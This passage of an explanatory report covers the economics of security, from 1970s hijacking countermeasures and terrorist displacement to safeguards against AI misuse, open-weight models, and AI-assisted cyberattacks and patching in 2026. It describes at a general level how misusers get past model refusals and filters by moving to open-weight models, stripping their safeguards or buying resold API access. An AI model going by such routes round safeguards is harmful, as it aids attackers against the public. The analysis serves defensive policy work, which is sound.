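| October 1970 | Cuba makes hijacking a crime | Deterrence |
| Late 1970 | Armed marshals, about 1,200 at their peak, join selected flights | Both |
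| January 1972 | FAA orders tighter screening of passengers and baggage | Hardening |
| 5 January 1973 | Airlines must search every passenger and carry-on bag for weapons | Mainly hardening |
| February 1973 | The US and Cuba agree to return or prosecute hijackers | Deterrence |
| February 1973 | FAA requires police officers at every passenger checkpoint | Both |

Hijackings in which the hijacker took a ransom and escaped by parachute ended in 1972, before the universal searches began. In November 1971 a man using the name D. B. Cooper parachuted from an aircraft with $200,000 in ransom, and nobody has ever found him. Seventeen others tried to copy him, and all failed. Three were shot dead, and the 11 who went to prison got an average of 43 years. A change to the aircraft they used also stopped the rear doors from opening in flight.

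Other successful hijackings also appear to have inspired imitators, as Cooper's did. Dugan and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that each successful American hijacking for ransom led to two more attempts, while failed ones led to none. Their own data show attempts becoming more frequent after a run of successes. If success encourages imitation, a measure that makes hijackings fail also prevents some later attempts.

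In 1973 Landes counted one US hijacking, and there were ten more by September 1976. The authorities caught every one of those hijackers.

### How many hijackings each measure prevented

Landes built a statistical model of US hijackings from 1961 to 1972, before the universal searches. It related the number of hijackings in each quarter to the chance of being caught, the chance of going to prison and the length of the sentence. Landes then used it to predict what would have happened from 1973 to September 1976 if universal screening had not begun and the chance of being caught had stayed at its 1972 level. The model predicted between 52 and 71 hijackings instead of the actual 11, so the new measures prevented between 41 and 60. (The paper's summary gives the upper figure as 67, but its cost calculations use 60.)

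To separate the causes of the reduction in hijackings, Landes ran the prediction again with the actual, higher chance of being caught after 1972. This higher chance accounted for about 45% of the reduction. The other 55% was due to the screening itself, which would catch an armed passenger before boarding. The agreement with Cuba can explain only a small part of the 45%, because by 1972 only a quarter of hijackers were trying to get there. By this reasoning, the agreement prevented at most five to seven hijackings.

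The total is more reliable than the split between screening and captures. Screening also helps to catch hijackers on board, because a crew has good reason to think that someone who has passed a metal detector is bluffing about a gun, so some of the 45% attributed to captures belongs to screening. But the model assumes that the chance of being caught was already 81% in 1972, while elsewhere Landes puts the share of hijackers caught that year at 60%. If 60% is closer to what hijackers believed, the later rise in captures explains more of the decline, and screening explains less than 55%.

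Hijacking may also have been a fad that was about to end. Landes tested this by using hijackings in other countries to measure the fad's strength. Halving the fad's strength between 1968 and 1972 would have prevented about 19 to 23 American hijackings, whereas raising the average chance of being caught from 45% to 80% would have prevented 68 to 78. Foreign hijackings are an imperfect measure because other countries were changing their security too. Still, American arrests and sentences did not predict hijackings abroad, which they probably would have done if their link to American hijackings were a coincidence.

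Metal detectors seem to have deterred even mentally disturbed people. Before 1973, 15 of the 60 hijackers caught went to mental institutions, compared with two of the 12 caught afterwards. That share should have risen if the detectors had deterred only rational people, though 12 people are too few to prove much.

Screening added about $194 million to security costs over the period, or 26 cents per passenger and between $3.2 million and $9.3 million per hijacking prevented. Landes called the cost "enormous" and calculated that it was worth paying only if being hijacked cost the average passenger between about $77,000 and $219,000. Those figures are in 1974 dollars, and most people would have paid much less to avoid being diverted to Havana. The calculation left out the possibility of a hijacking like those of September 2001, which killed just under 3,000 people. The probability of such an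 attack would have been hard to estimate in 1978, but preventing rare disasters can account for most of a security measure's benefits.

### Separating measures that began together

Dugan and colleagues had far more data, covering 1,101 attempted hijackings worldwide between 1931 and 2003. They analysed the 826 with the best records, which run from 1947 to 1985, and estimated how each measure changed the rate of new attempts, using the number of days from one attempt to the next. Three of the measures began within about a month in early 1973, so they could estimate only the combined effect. The table converts their coefficients into percentages:

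| Type of hijacking | Cases | Change in rate after early 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 826 | −61% |
| From US airports | 265 | −80% |
| From airports elsewhere | 556 | −48% |
| Diverted to Cuba | 272 | −62% |
| Non-terrorist | 700 | −63% |
| Terrorist | 123 | −47% (not significant) |

No statistical method can separate the effect of the metal detectors from that of the police officers beside them, because both were introduced at the same airports, for the same passengers, one month apart. Only hijackings during that month could help distinguish the two effects, and Landes counted only one hijacking in all of 1973.

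Cuba made hijacking a crime more than two years before the searches began, so the effect of the law is easier to separate from the effect of the searches. After the law, the rate of hijackings to Cuba fell by 34% and the rate from US airports by 39%, with no clear change in other groups. This is the best evidence in the study that punishment deterred hijackers. But Landes notes that Americans were learning at about that time how Cuba treated hijackers, partly from some who had returned. That news would have made hijacking a plane to Cuba less attractive even without the law.

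The effects of measures that apply to different people can also be roughly separated. The 1973 agreement affected only hijackings to Cuba, while the searches affected every departure from an American airport. Hijackings to Cuba fell by 62%, compared with 80% for all departures from the US. They should have fallen the most if the agreement had mattered a great deal, so it probably added little, as Landes also concluded. The comparison is imperfect because more than 40% of the flights diverted to Cuba left from other countries, which mostly installed detectors later.

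The January 1972 order on tighter screening applied only at American airports, but the model shows hijackings falling by 40% elsewhere and rising in the United States. The order can hardly have caused that, so the model's results must also reflect other events. This is a reason for caution about all of these estimates.

Other countries installed metal detectors on different dates, much as Dutch car models got immobilisers in different years. Those dates would have allowed a better test, but Dugan and colleagues had no records of them.

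### Who had an alternative

Someone who wanted to go to Cuba had no good substitute for a hijacking, because kidnapping a diplomat or bombing an office would not get them there. So u in the formula was low, and most of these people probably stayed at home once it became difficult to board with a gun.

A group that wanted publicity or the release of prisoners could seize a building, kidnap a businessman or kill an official instead of hijacking an aircraft. The economist Walter Enders, quoted in the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, compares such groups to firms that have to economise on scarce resources. If one type of attack starts to require more resources, they switch to a similar one.

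The measures of 1973 should therefore have prevented more hijackings by ordinary offenders than by terrorists. Dugan and colleagues interpret their results this way, but the evidence is weak. The rate fell by 63% for non-terrorists and by 47% for terrorists, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance more than 40% of the time. With only 123 terrorist hijackings, the true change for terrorists could be anything from a fall of 77% to a rise of 17%, so we can't tell whether they responded to the new measures.

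The threat of punishment has a poor record of deterring terrorists. *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler, 2003) describes two American laws from October 1984 that allowed life imprisonment for taking American hostages and offered rewards for information about terrorists. Neither had any detectable effect on attacks against Americans. Most of these attacks took place in foreign countries that were unlikely to extradite the attackers, so the probability of punishment, q, was close to zero. United Nations conventions against hijacking and attacks on diplomats had no measurable effect either. After the United States bombed Libya in 1986, terrorism rose for a few months and then returned to its old level.

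### What terrorists did instead

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, looked directly for substitution in quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. They used a vector autoregression, which predicts the number of each type of attack from the recent numbers of every type, and tested whether those numbers shifted when a new policy began. Because this method tracks different types of attack together, it can detect a rise in kidnappings that a study of hijackings alone would miss.

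After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell, while kidnappings, other hostage-takings and assassinations rose. Sandler reports 14 fewer hijackings a quarter, almost 12 more hostage incidents away from aircraft and seven more assassinations. That looks like 19 new attacks for every 14 prevented.

Displacement can't explain all of that increase. Landes's figures imply that the whole world had only about 15 hijackings a quarter between 1968 and 1972, so a fall of 14 must include many by people who just wanted to go to Cuba and are unlikely to have turned to assassination instead. Dugan and colleagues classified about 15% of the hijackings in their data as terrorist. If that share is roughly right for the early 1970s, terrorists gave up about two hijackings a quarter, and would have had to replace each one with nine other attacks to produce the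 whole increase. Some substitution probably occurred, but something else must have caused much of the rise, and a model that tests for a shift in early 1973 can't separate the two causes.

Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter‐Terrorism Strategies*, found more than 20,000 studies of terrorism, but only seven contained a moderately rigorous evaluation of a counterterrorism programme. They pooled five studies of airport security. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates such research, reports that this showed about six fewer hijackings and seven more attacks of other kinds in each period, with no significant change in the total. Four of the five studies used data from 1968 to 1988, so they largely describe the same events and provide less confirmation than five independent studies would.

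Some hijackers instead switched to weapons that metal detectors do not detect. Sandler notes that terrorists took up plastic guns and bottles of flammable liquid. News reports then spread the idea to other groups. Hijackings from American airports reached 20 in 1980 and 21 in 1983, according to Dugan and colleagues, though there were none from 1992 to 1999.

Embassies show a similar pattern. The United States fortified its embassies and missions in October 1976, and attacks on American diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter to just over three. But assassinations of diplomats and military staff outside their protected compounds increased. Sandler concludes that designing security around a single type of attack is a mistake. An embassy that builds a wall should expect attacks on the ambassador's car and protect those journeys too.

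Here too, more than one thing changed. HSToday, a homeland security news site, points out that embassy takeovers declined as governments fortified the buildings and became less willing to meet hostage-takers' demands. The first change lowered p and the second lowered B. The total number of takeovers doesn't show how much each change contributed.

### Were the replacement attacks deadlier?

If terrorists replaced hijackings with assassinations, the displacement made things worse, because most hijackings at the time killed no one. According to the US National Science Foundation, which funded some of this research, Sandler concluded that attacking people instead of buildings may have meant fewer incidents but more suffering.

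The death toll is consistent with this. By Sandler's figures, international terrorism killed an average of 93 people a year from 1969 to 1972 and 277 a year from 1973 to 1976, while the number of attacks rose by only about a fifth. But these figures do not show that airport security led to more deaths, because they include every kind of attack, and a few large bombings can account for most of a year's deaths.

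Later research is mostly more reassuring. *Unstoppable?* (Hsu, 2011) examined three counterterrorism measures and looked for changes in weapons, targets and types of attack. The measures worked, in most cases without displacement. The University at Albany's *Can Terror Prevention Strategies Backfire?* (2017) describes a study by Hsu and McDowall of attacks from 1970 to 2001. The study tested whether terrorists used more force to overcome better security, and found that attacks on aviation and American diplomatic targets had not become deadlier. But this finding covers only the protected targets, so it would not include, for example, a diplomat shot on the way home from a fortified embassy.

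The security measures introduced after the September 2001 attacks provide another test. Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, expected that if the measures displaced terrorism, attacks would fall inside the United States and rise against American targets abroad. They did not find this pattern.

More worryingly, the same researchers found two years later that the share of attacks on American targets abroad that killed someone rose from 23% before October 2001 to about 64% afterwards (Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall, 2020, *A Deadlier Post-9/11 Terrorism Landscape for the USA Abroad*). The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq account for much of this, and without those two countries the rise was 18 percentage points.

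The share of attacks that are fatal can rise without an increase in the number of fatal attacks. Suppose there had been 100 attacks, 23 of them fatal, and better security then stopped 64 of the nonfatal ones and none of the fatal ones. The fatal share would rise from 23% to 64% (23 of 36). To show malign displacement, researchers would need to find that the number of fatal attacks rose because terrorists had switched from something less harmful.

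## Restricting who can use capable AI models

Metal detectors worked partly because every passenger had to walk through the same few gates. AI companies that run their models on their own computers have a similar checkpoint, since every request passes through their systems and they can refuse to answer it. But someone they turn away may be able to download another model and run it with no checks at all, an alternative that a hijacker turned away in 1973 didn't have.

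### What an AI company can do

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes the safeguards a hypothetical company might use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plans, which also include limits on who gets access. The last column of the table below shows how each measure affects an attacker, using the formula given at the start.

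| Measure | How it works | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The company trains the model to decline requests that could help someone cause serious harm | Lowers p, raises c |
| Filters | Separate programs check each request and each answer, and block the harmful ones | Lowers p, raises c |
| Identity checks | Users prove who they are before they can open an account | Raises c and q |
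| Vetted access | Only approved users, such as security teams, get the most dangerous abilities | Lowers p for everyone else |
| Account bans | The company suspends and then bans people who keep making suspicious requests | Raises c |
| Reports to police | Staff review the worst cases and pass them to the authorities | Raises q |

Removing the dangerous knowledge from a model altogether would be better than any of these, but Shah and colleagues say nobody has done it reliably and that it might make the model too much worse at legitimate work.

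Similarly, a strict filter hinders defenders as well as attackers, because a security engineer testing a hospital's network asks many of the same questions as someone who wants to break into it. Developers can avoid this problem by vetting users. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, only to selected defenders.

How well a ban works depends on how the company checks identity. If opening a new account takes only an email address and five minutes, a banned user can return under another name, just as booter operators came back with new web addresses. The company that Clymer and colleagues describe therefore verifies identities through a service such as login.gov, the US government's sign-in system. A banned user then has to pass the check again as somebody else, which takes longer and is likely to look suspicious. The drawback is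 that every honest customer has to hand over identity documents too.

### How much harm the safeguards prevent

No safeguard stops everyone, so a company needs a way to decide whether its safeguards are good enough. Clymer and colleagues show how it could do this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Their example covers only novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and it counts an attempt only once a novice has spent more than two weeks on it.

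The calculation goes like this:

1. Experts estimate how many attempts novices will make each year, how long each person will keep trying, and how much damage a success would do.
2. They estimate the chance of success for each length of time, without the company's AI assistant and then with a version of it that answers everything.
3. The company pays a red team, a group of skilled testers, to try to get answers to a list of harmful requests. It records how long they need and scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unrestricted assistant's).
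4. The company adds this time to the attacker's schedule. If a job takes one month with an unrestricted assistant and the safeguards cost another two, the attacker needs three.

In the main test, the company gives testers a time penalty instead of banning them, because constant bans would make the results erratic. To set the size of the penalty, a separate team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks after a ban.

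The expected harm per year is then

R = a · D · (average of p(t) over all attempts)

Here a is the number of attempts, D is the damage each success does, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who keeps trying for time t. The company works out R with its assistant and without it. The difference, which Clymer and colleagues call uplift, is the harm the assistant adds.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that novices make 20 attempts a year, that each success does $100 million of damage, and that the safeguards make everything take three times as long.

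| Time before giving up | Attempts per year | Chance of success, no assistant | Assistant without safeguards | Assistant with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 6 | 0% | 5% | 1% |
| 6 months | 4 | 1% | 15% | 3% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Expected harm per year | | $4 million | $100 million | $18 million |

The last column comes from the one before it. With safeguards, a novice gets only as far in three months as they would have in one month without them, so a three-month attempt has a 1% chance of success. In six months they get as far as they would have in two, and one-month attempts fail.

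The unrestricted assistant adds $96 million of expected harm a year, and the version with safeguards adds $14 million. A company with a self-imposed limit of $20 million could therefore release only the version with safeguards. The safeguards don't make any attack impossible, but they remove about 85% of the added harm because most novices give up before they get enough help.

Safeguards can become less effective after release, when far more people are looking for holes in them, so Clymer and colleagues want the red team to keep testing. They also simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. With their example figures, the risk took three months to cross the limit, because each attempt at misuse takes so long. A company that repaired the safeguards or withdrew the assistant within a month would be in time. This reasoning fails for attacks that need only a few requests or a few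 days, which they leave as an open problem. The reasoning probably suits biological weapons better than hacking.

They call it a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. It also leaves out deterrence, because it treats the number of attempts, a, as fixed. If fear that the company will call the police stops a novice from starting, that lowers a, but the model counts a ban only as lost time. Fixing a also leaves out the risk that an assistant will tempt more people to try by making attacks look easy, as in Murray and colleagues' models of cyberattacks.

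### The open-weight alternative

Uplift is measured against the risk that would exist without the company's own assistant, so the baseline should include any other AI an attacker can use. Suppose another developer releases an open-weight model with no working safeguards, and the three groups in the table have success rates of 0.5%, 2% and 6% when they use it. All three would do better than with the protected assistant. If they all switch, the expected harm is $41 million a year.

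Total harm has more than doubled, from $18 million to $41 million, although by the company's own accounts its assistant has become safer. The assistant used to add $14 million of harm and now adds none, because no attacker wants to use it. The safeguards are still useful, because without them attackers would choose the assistant over the weaker open-weight model and do $100 million of harm. But that benefit shrinks as the open-weight model improves, and it disappears once the two models are equally capable.

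The value of the safeguards therefore depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate of the gap in general ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the average gap at about four months.

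The gap seems to be somewhat wider for hacking. In *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in October. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch's index of hacking ability. Claude Mythos Preview had scored 165 when Anthropic restricted it in April, and the best closed models had since reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

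The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an earlier version, GLM-5.2, in the summer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag behind the frontier of four months on 70 short tasks and just under seven months on a simulated attack against a company network. The lag was six to ten months for most of 2025. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the results compare the models but don't show how they would do against a well-run company.

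Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones depend heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on those whose questions are secret. Open-weight models may do better on public tests because their developers have trained them on similar questions. All these estimates measure the gap from the date a closed model goes on sale, but companies may have had equally good models in private for some time before that.

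A lag of a few months would matter less if open-weight models came with safeguards that lasted. They generally don't, AISI explains, because people who have copies on their own machines can remove the safeguards the developer trained in, and the developer can't monitor them, ban anyone or take the model back. Some models have hardly any safeguards to begin with. SaferAI, a non-profit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky hacking and biology tasks it was set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about its successor in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but they acknowledge that the model can help defenders.

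### What attackers are using

In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. The agency said the attackers combine widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). An API lets a customer's software use a company's model, and the resellers sell that access to people without their own account. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use the most prominent of the hacking programs.

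Unlike use of an open-weight model, resold access still sends requests through the company's own system, so refusal training and filters still apply. Identity checks and bans don't work as well, because the name on the account belongs to the reseller or to a customer whose login details someone has stolen. But a company that finds a reseller can cut off all of that reseller's customers at once.

The NCSC's report is consistent with safeguards displacing attackers, but it doesn't measure displacement. The agency saw which tools the attackers used, not why they chose them. Some may have switched to open-weight models after a company blocked them, and others may have picked one from the start because it was cheaper. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a less capable Chinese model. At those prices, many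 attackers would use open-weight models even if no company had safeguards.

Reports of attacks also leave out people who gave up after a refusal, so nobody can work out what share of blocked users found another route. An AI company knows how many accounts it has banned but can't track their owners after they leave, and the victim of an attack rarely knows which model helped the attacker. A better test would compare attacks before and after one large company tightens its rules on a known date, as researchers did with the closures of booters. But those researchers counted attacks using decoy computers, and decoys can't show whether a blocked user was behind an attack.

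A refusal probably often stops casual users but seldom stops committed ones. Most of vDOS's PayPal customers similarly gave up rather than switch to Bitcoin. But switching to another AI model may be easier than switching to Bitcoin, so a larger share of users could do it.

### Bans, lawsuits and longer sentences

AI companies publish reports on the hackers and fraudsters they have caught, partly to show others that they are watching. A ban from one company's service can be quick and fairly certain, as researchers who study punishment recommend, but it is also very mild, since the offender loses little more than a subscription.

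The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that Anthropic can see misuse only of its own models. More sophisticated attackers may go elsewhere to avoid being watched, so the company's data probably understate what the most capable ones are doing. This is also a problem for deterrence, because monitoring raises the chance of getting caught on a commercial model and so gives careful criminals another reason to use an open-weight model that keeps no records that police could obtain.

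Microsoft has used the courts to pursue the people behind the accounts. In December 2024 it sued a group it calls Storm-2139, alleging that members used stolen customer logins to access its AI services and sold that access to others, some of whom made fake intimate images of celebrities. A court allowed the company to seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025 Microsoft named four alleged developers, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It reported that members had begun to speculate about who else would be named, and that some blamed each other.

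That resembles the mistrust among booter users after the police seizures, but it doesn't show that fewer people bought access. The NCSC was still warning about resellers nearly two years later. A civil lawsuit also can't send anyone to prison, and an American court has little power over a defendant in Iran.

Prosecutors can usually use ordinary criminal law to charge people who misuse AI. In October 2024, for example, a Tokyo court gave a man a suspended three-year sentence for creating a computer virus with help from chatbots. Some politicians want heavier penalties for crimes committed with AI. The AI Fraud Deterrence Act, which two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in November 2025, would raise maximum fines for several kinds of fraud and for money laundering to between $1 million and $2 million. It would also set maximum prison terms of 20 to 30 years for offenders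 who use AI, according to *New legislation targets scammers that use AI to deceive* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2025).

The bill has made little progress. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it as "Introduced" in June 2026, and the bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

The bill would probably deter few people even if it passed. Federal law already allows 20 years in prison for wire fraud, which covers most online scams, and 30 years if the fraud affects a bank. The bill's prison terms are much the same, so the main change would be to the fines. Scammers who expect never to be caught have no reason to care about either, and those who work from countries that won't extradite them are often right to expect that. The research on certainty suggests that the money would be better spent on investigators who can trace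 scammers through the records that AI companies, banks and telephone networks already keep.

A penalty that applies only to AI-assisted fraud could still help by persuading a few fraudsters to work without AI. This would be benign displacement, because they would reach fewer victims. But this too works only if they expect someone to catch them and prove that they used AI.

### Buying time

Safeguards on closed models can delay when dangerous abilities become available to everyone. AISI describes this lag as preparation time for defenders. The safeguards can't stop people from misusing open-weight models, and deterrence is weak against those people too. The delay still has some value, as the methamphetamine shortage of 1995 did, even though supply eventually recovered.

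Controlling who can build and use an AI capability gets harder as more developers acquire it, and the controls block good uses along with bad ones. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues therefore argue that society should also reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread. Shah and colleagues include a version of this idea, called "societal readiness", in Google DeepMind's plans. AI would help fix flaws in critical infrastructure quickly enough that attackers with a dangerous model still couldn't do severe harm.

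In Clymer and colleagues' calculation, such measures lower the damage from a successful attack, or the chance of success with or without AI, but don't make safeguards harder to evade. In the earlier example, a measure that halved every novice's chance of success would cut the harm from the open-weight model from $41 million to $20.5 million. Better safeguards on the company's assistant would not reduce that harm, because those attackers have already switched to the open-weight model.

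Three to seven months is a short time to prepare. Many Hyundai and Kia owners took far longer to get a free upgrade, and most organisations' computer systems are harder to fix than a car. But each new generation of models starts a new period of delay, and the hardening done in one period remains useful in the next.

Nobody knows how well most of these preparations would work. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list many of them, from checks on DNA orders to offline backups and vaccine stockpiles, and find little concrete evidence of how effective they are against AI misuse. They call all of them "resilience", a term they use to include hardening. They also note that individual companies tend to spend too little on them because the benefits are spread so widely, which also made LoJack hard to sell. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion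 to causes that include this work, but Bengio and colleagues still consider known spending small compared with investment in AI itself.

AI tools for defence can also help attackers. A program that finds software flaws for engineers to fix will find the same flaws for attackers. Bengio and colleagues warn that research meant to protect society could make the risks worse, and they cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. The hacking software used in the attacks in the NCSC's report itself began as a tool for authorised security tests. David Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, since automated defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on.

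This is a serious objection to publishing powerful tools for finding flaws, but a weak objection to hardening in general, because an attacker gains nothing from a hospital's backups or a second login step. The NCSC says that standard good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. For tools that help both sides, the objection is a reason to give them to defenders some months before anyone else, as vetted access does. Those months are useful only if defenders can find the flaws and get the fixes installed.

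## Securing software and infrastructure against AI-assisted hackers

Safeguards on AI models gave defenders a few extra months to repair their systems, but the attacks of late 2026 suggest that many did not use that time.

### The attacks of late 2026

Japan has unusually good figures, because companies there must report leaks of personal data within three to five days of discovering them. According to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), they reported 303 cases of unauthorised access in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October, about five times as many per day. The total since April was 2,094, compared with 1,256 in all of the previous fiscal year.

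That increase is too large to dismiss, but it may exaggerate the number of separate attacks. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) points out that a single attack on a cloud company can affect several of its customers. Each customer may then file a report. The article links many of the breaches to AI tools but gives no number.

On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers had been using AI against governments, police forces and critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) describes tools that automate every step, from the first scan of a target to the theft of its data. They combine several small configuration mistakes to take control of the whole system. The FBI did not announce any arrests or name any culprits (Skinner, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*,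 2026). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American government and infrastructure networks, had responded to "numerous" attacks of this kind.

The biggest scare came on 21 October, when the public learned of two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. An attacker could use them to take full control of a server. In a letter of 17 November, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds cited the PHP flaws and the Japanese breaches and urged the White House's AI task force to launch a national defensive effort (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026).

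According to Whittaker (2026), *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, researchers found several worrying PHP bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a team called Calif used AI to turn the bugs into working attacks. This differs slightly from the senators' account, which credits AI with uncovering the flaws. If Whittaker is right, software makers need to recheck old bugs that they judged harmless, as well as search for new ones.

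### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

To secure software against a flaw, someone has to find the flaw, the software's maker has to write a fix, the maker and its customers have to test it, and then every user has to install it. A system stays vulnerable until the fix is installed.

The first three steps went well for PHP. Calif reported the flaws to the PHP Foundation, the non-profit that maintains the language, and months of secret work followed to get fixes to the largest web hosts before the announcement. The secret mostly held, but Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports attacks from 17 October, four days before the announcement, so a few skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

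On the day, Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, began filtering out attacks at 3:02 a.m. UTC, according to *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026). This protected sites that had not yet installed the fixes. Some governments and companies took their websites offline. Attackers began trying to exploit the flaws on a large scale soon after the fixes came out, but the wave of successful break-ins that Whittaker had expected did not come at first.

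Installation was much slower. Nine days after the announcement, Whittaker wrote that millions of websites and servers were still vulnerable. The flaws affect every version of PHP from 5.4 onwards, but Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* lists no official fix for version 8.1 or earlier. Owners of sites running those older versions have to upgrade PHP, which can break the site.

Hospitals and water utilities find it harder to install security fixes than most website owners do. A hospital can't switch off its intensive care computers for an hour the way a shop can take down its website, and an update that breaks a medical device could harm a patient. Cantwell and Rounds write that testing and installing fixes across connected systems can take weeks or months. Microsoft published a fix for a serious Windows flaw in March 2017, and 59 days later the WannaCry attack used that flaw and disrupted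 at least 80 of England's 236 National Health Service trusts.

Faster discovery doesn't help such places much, as a simple example shows. Once a fix is public, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw. Suppose that before AI this takes them 30 days, and that a hospital needs 90 days to install the fix. The figures in this example are invented.

| Days needed | Before AI | AI speeds up both sides | Hospital also installs faster |
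|---|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| Write the fix | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| Test it at the maker | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Install it at the hospital | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| Total until the hospital is safe | 141 | 98 | 18 |
| Attackers build an attack from the fix | 30 | 2 | 2 |
| Days the hospital is open to that attack | 60 | 88 | 8 |

AI cuts the maker's work from 51 days to eight, but the hospital is open to attack for 28 days longer than before. Cutting the hospital's installation time to ten days protects it far more than anything the maker can do.

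Faster discovery would still help against attackers who already knew about the flaw. If they had known from the first day, finding it sooner would cut the hospital's exposure from 141 days to 98. The early attacks on PHP show that such attackers exist, but more attackers can exploit a published flaw than find a secret one.

More discoveries also mean more fixes to install. Krebs also reported that Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October 2026. One update can contain many fixes, but a small technical team still has to test it, and if updates arrive faster than the team can test them, the delay keeps growing. The Center for AI Safety's *AI is assisting cyberattacks* concludes that AI currently helps attackers more than defenders because attackers can scan thousands of systems for one flaw, while defenders fix one device at a time.

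Some defenses work without installing fixes. Cloudflare's filter is one, though it doesn't protect an old scanner on a hospital's internal network. The FBI recommends letting software disable stolen passwords and isolate infected machines automatically, with staff reviewing those actions afterwards. A false alarm could disconnect a machine a patient needs, so a hospital would have to choose carefully which machines the software may isolate.

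### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is the best-known attempt to give defenders a head start. When Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it offered the model to about a dozen large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. It also promised them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

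By then, Anthropic said, the model had already found thousands of serious flaws. The maintainers of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, fixed one that had been there for 27 years. But fewer than 1% of the flaws had a complete fix when the project began, partly because the project had only just started and partly because volunteers maintain much open-source software and have limited time to read bug reports.

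It is less clear how much better the model was than earlier ones. Epoch AI's June 2026 review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the existing trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was uncertain.

Defenders can also use a model's ability to exploit flaws, though it sounds more useful to attackers. A maintainer with 500 bug reports needs to know which ten would let somebody take over a server, and a model can identify them by building the attacks. The PHP bugs went unfixed for two years because nobody had shown that they were dangerous.

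The choice of partners makes sense because a fix to Windows or Linux can reach a huge number of computers. But it limits what Glasswing can achieve, because the project speeds up the first three steps and leaves the fourth to hospitals. The head start was also short, since by October the best open-weight model scored only slightly below Mythos Preview on Epoch's index of hacking ability. Six months is enough for Google to fix a browser that updates itself, but a water utility may keep the same control system for 15 years.

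### Who pays when operators can't

Small operators have good reasons to spend too little on security. Suppose better security would cost a town's water utility $100,000 a year and cut the annual chance of a serious attack by two percentage points. An attack would cost the utility $1 million and its customers $20 million. On average, the spending would save the utility $20,000 a year and its customers $400,000, so it would be worthwhile for the town as a whole but lose the utility money. LoJack had the same problem, because most of its benefit went to other car owners.

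Software makers could pay instead, as Hyundai and Kia eventually did for their ignition guards. A maker can spread the cost over every customer and often knows the product best. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, takes this approach by generally requiring manufacturers to supply security updates for at least five years, though medical devices have separate rules. But even when updates are free, someone at the hospital still has to install them.

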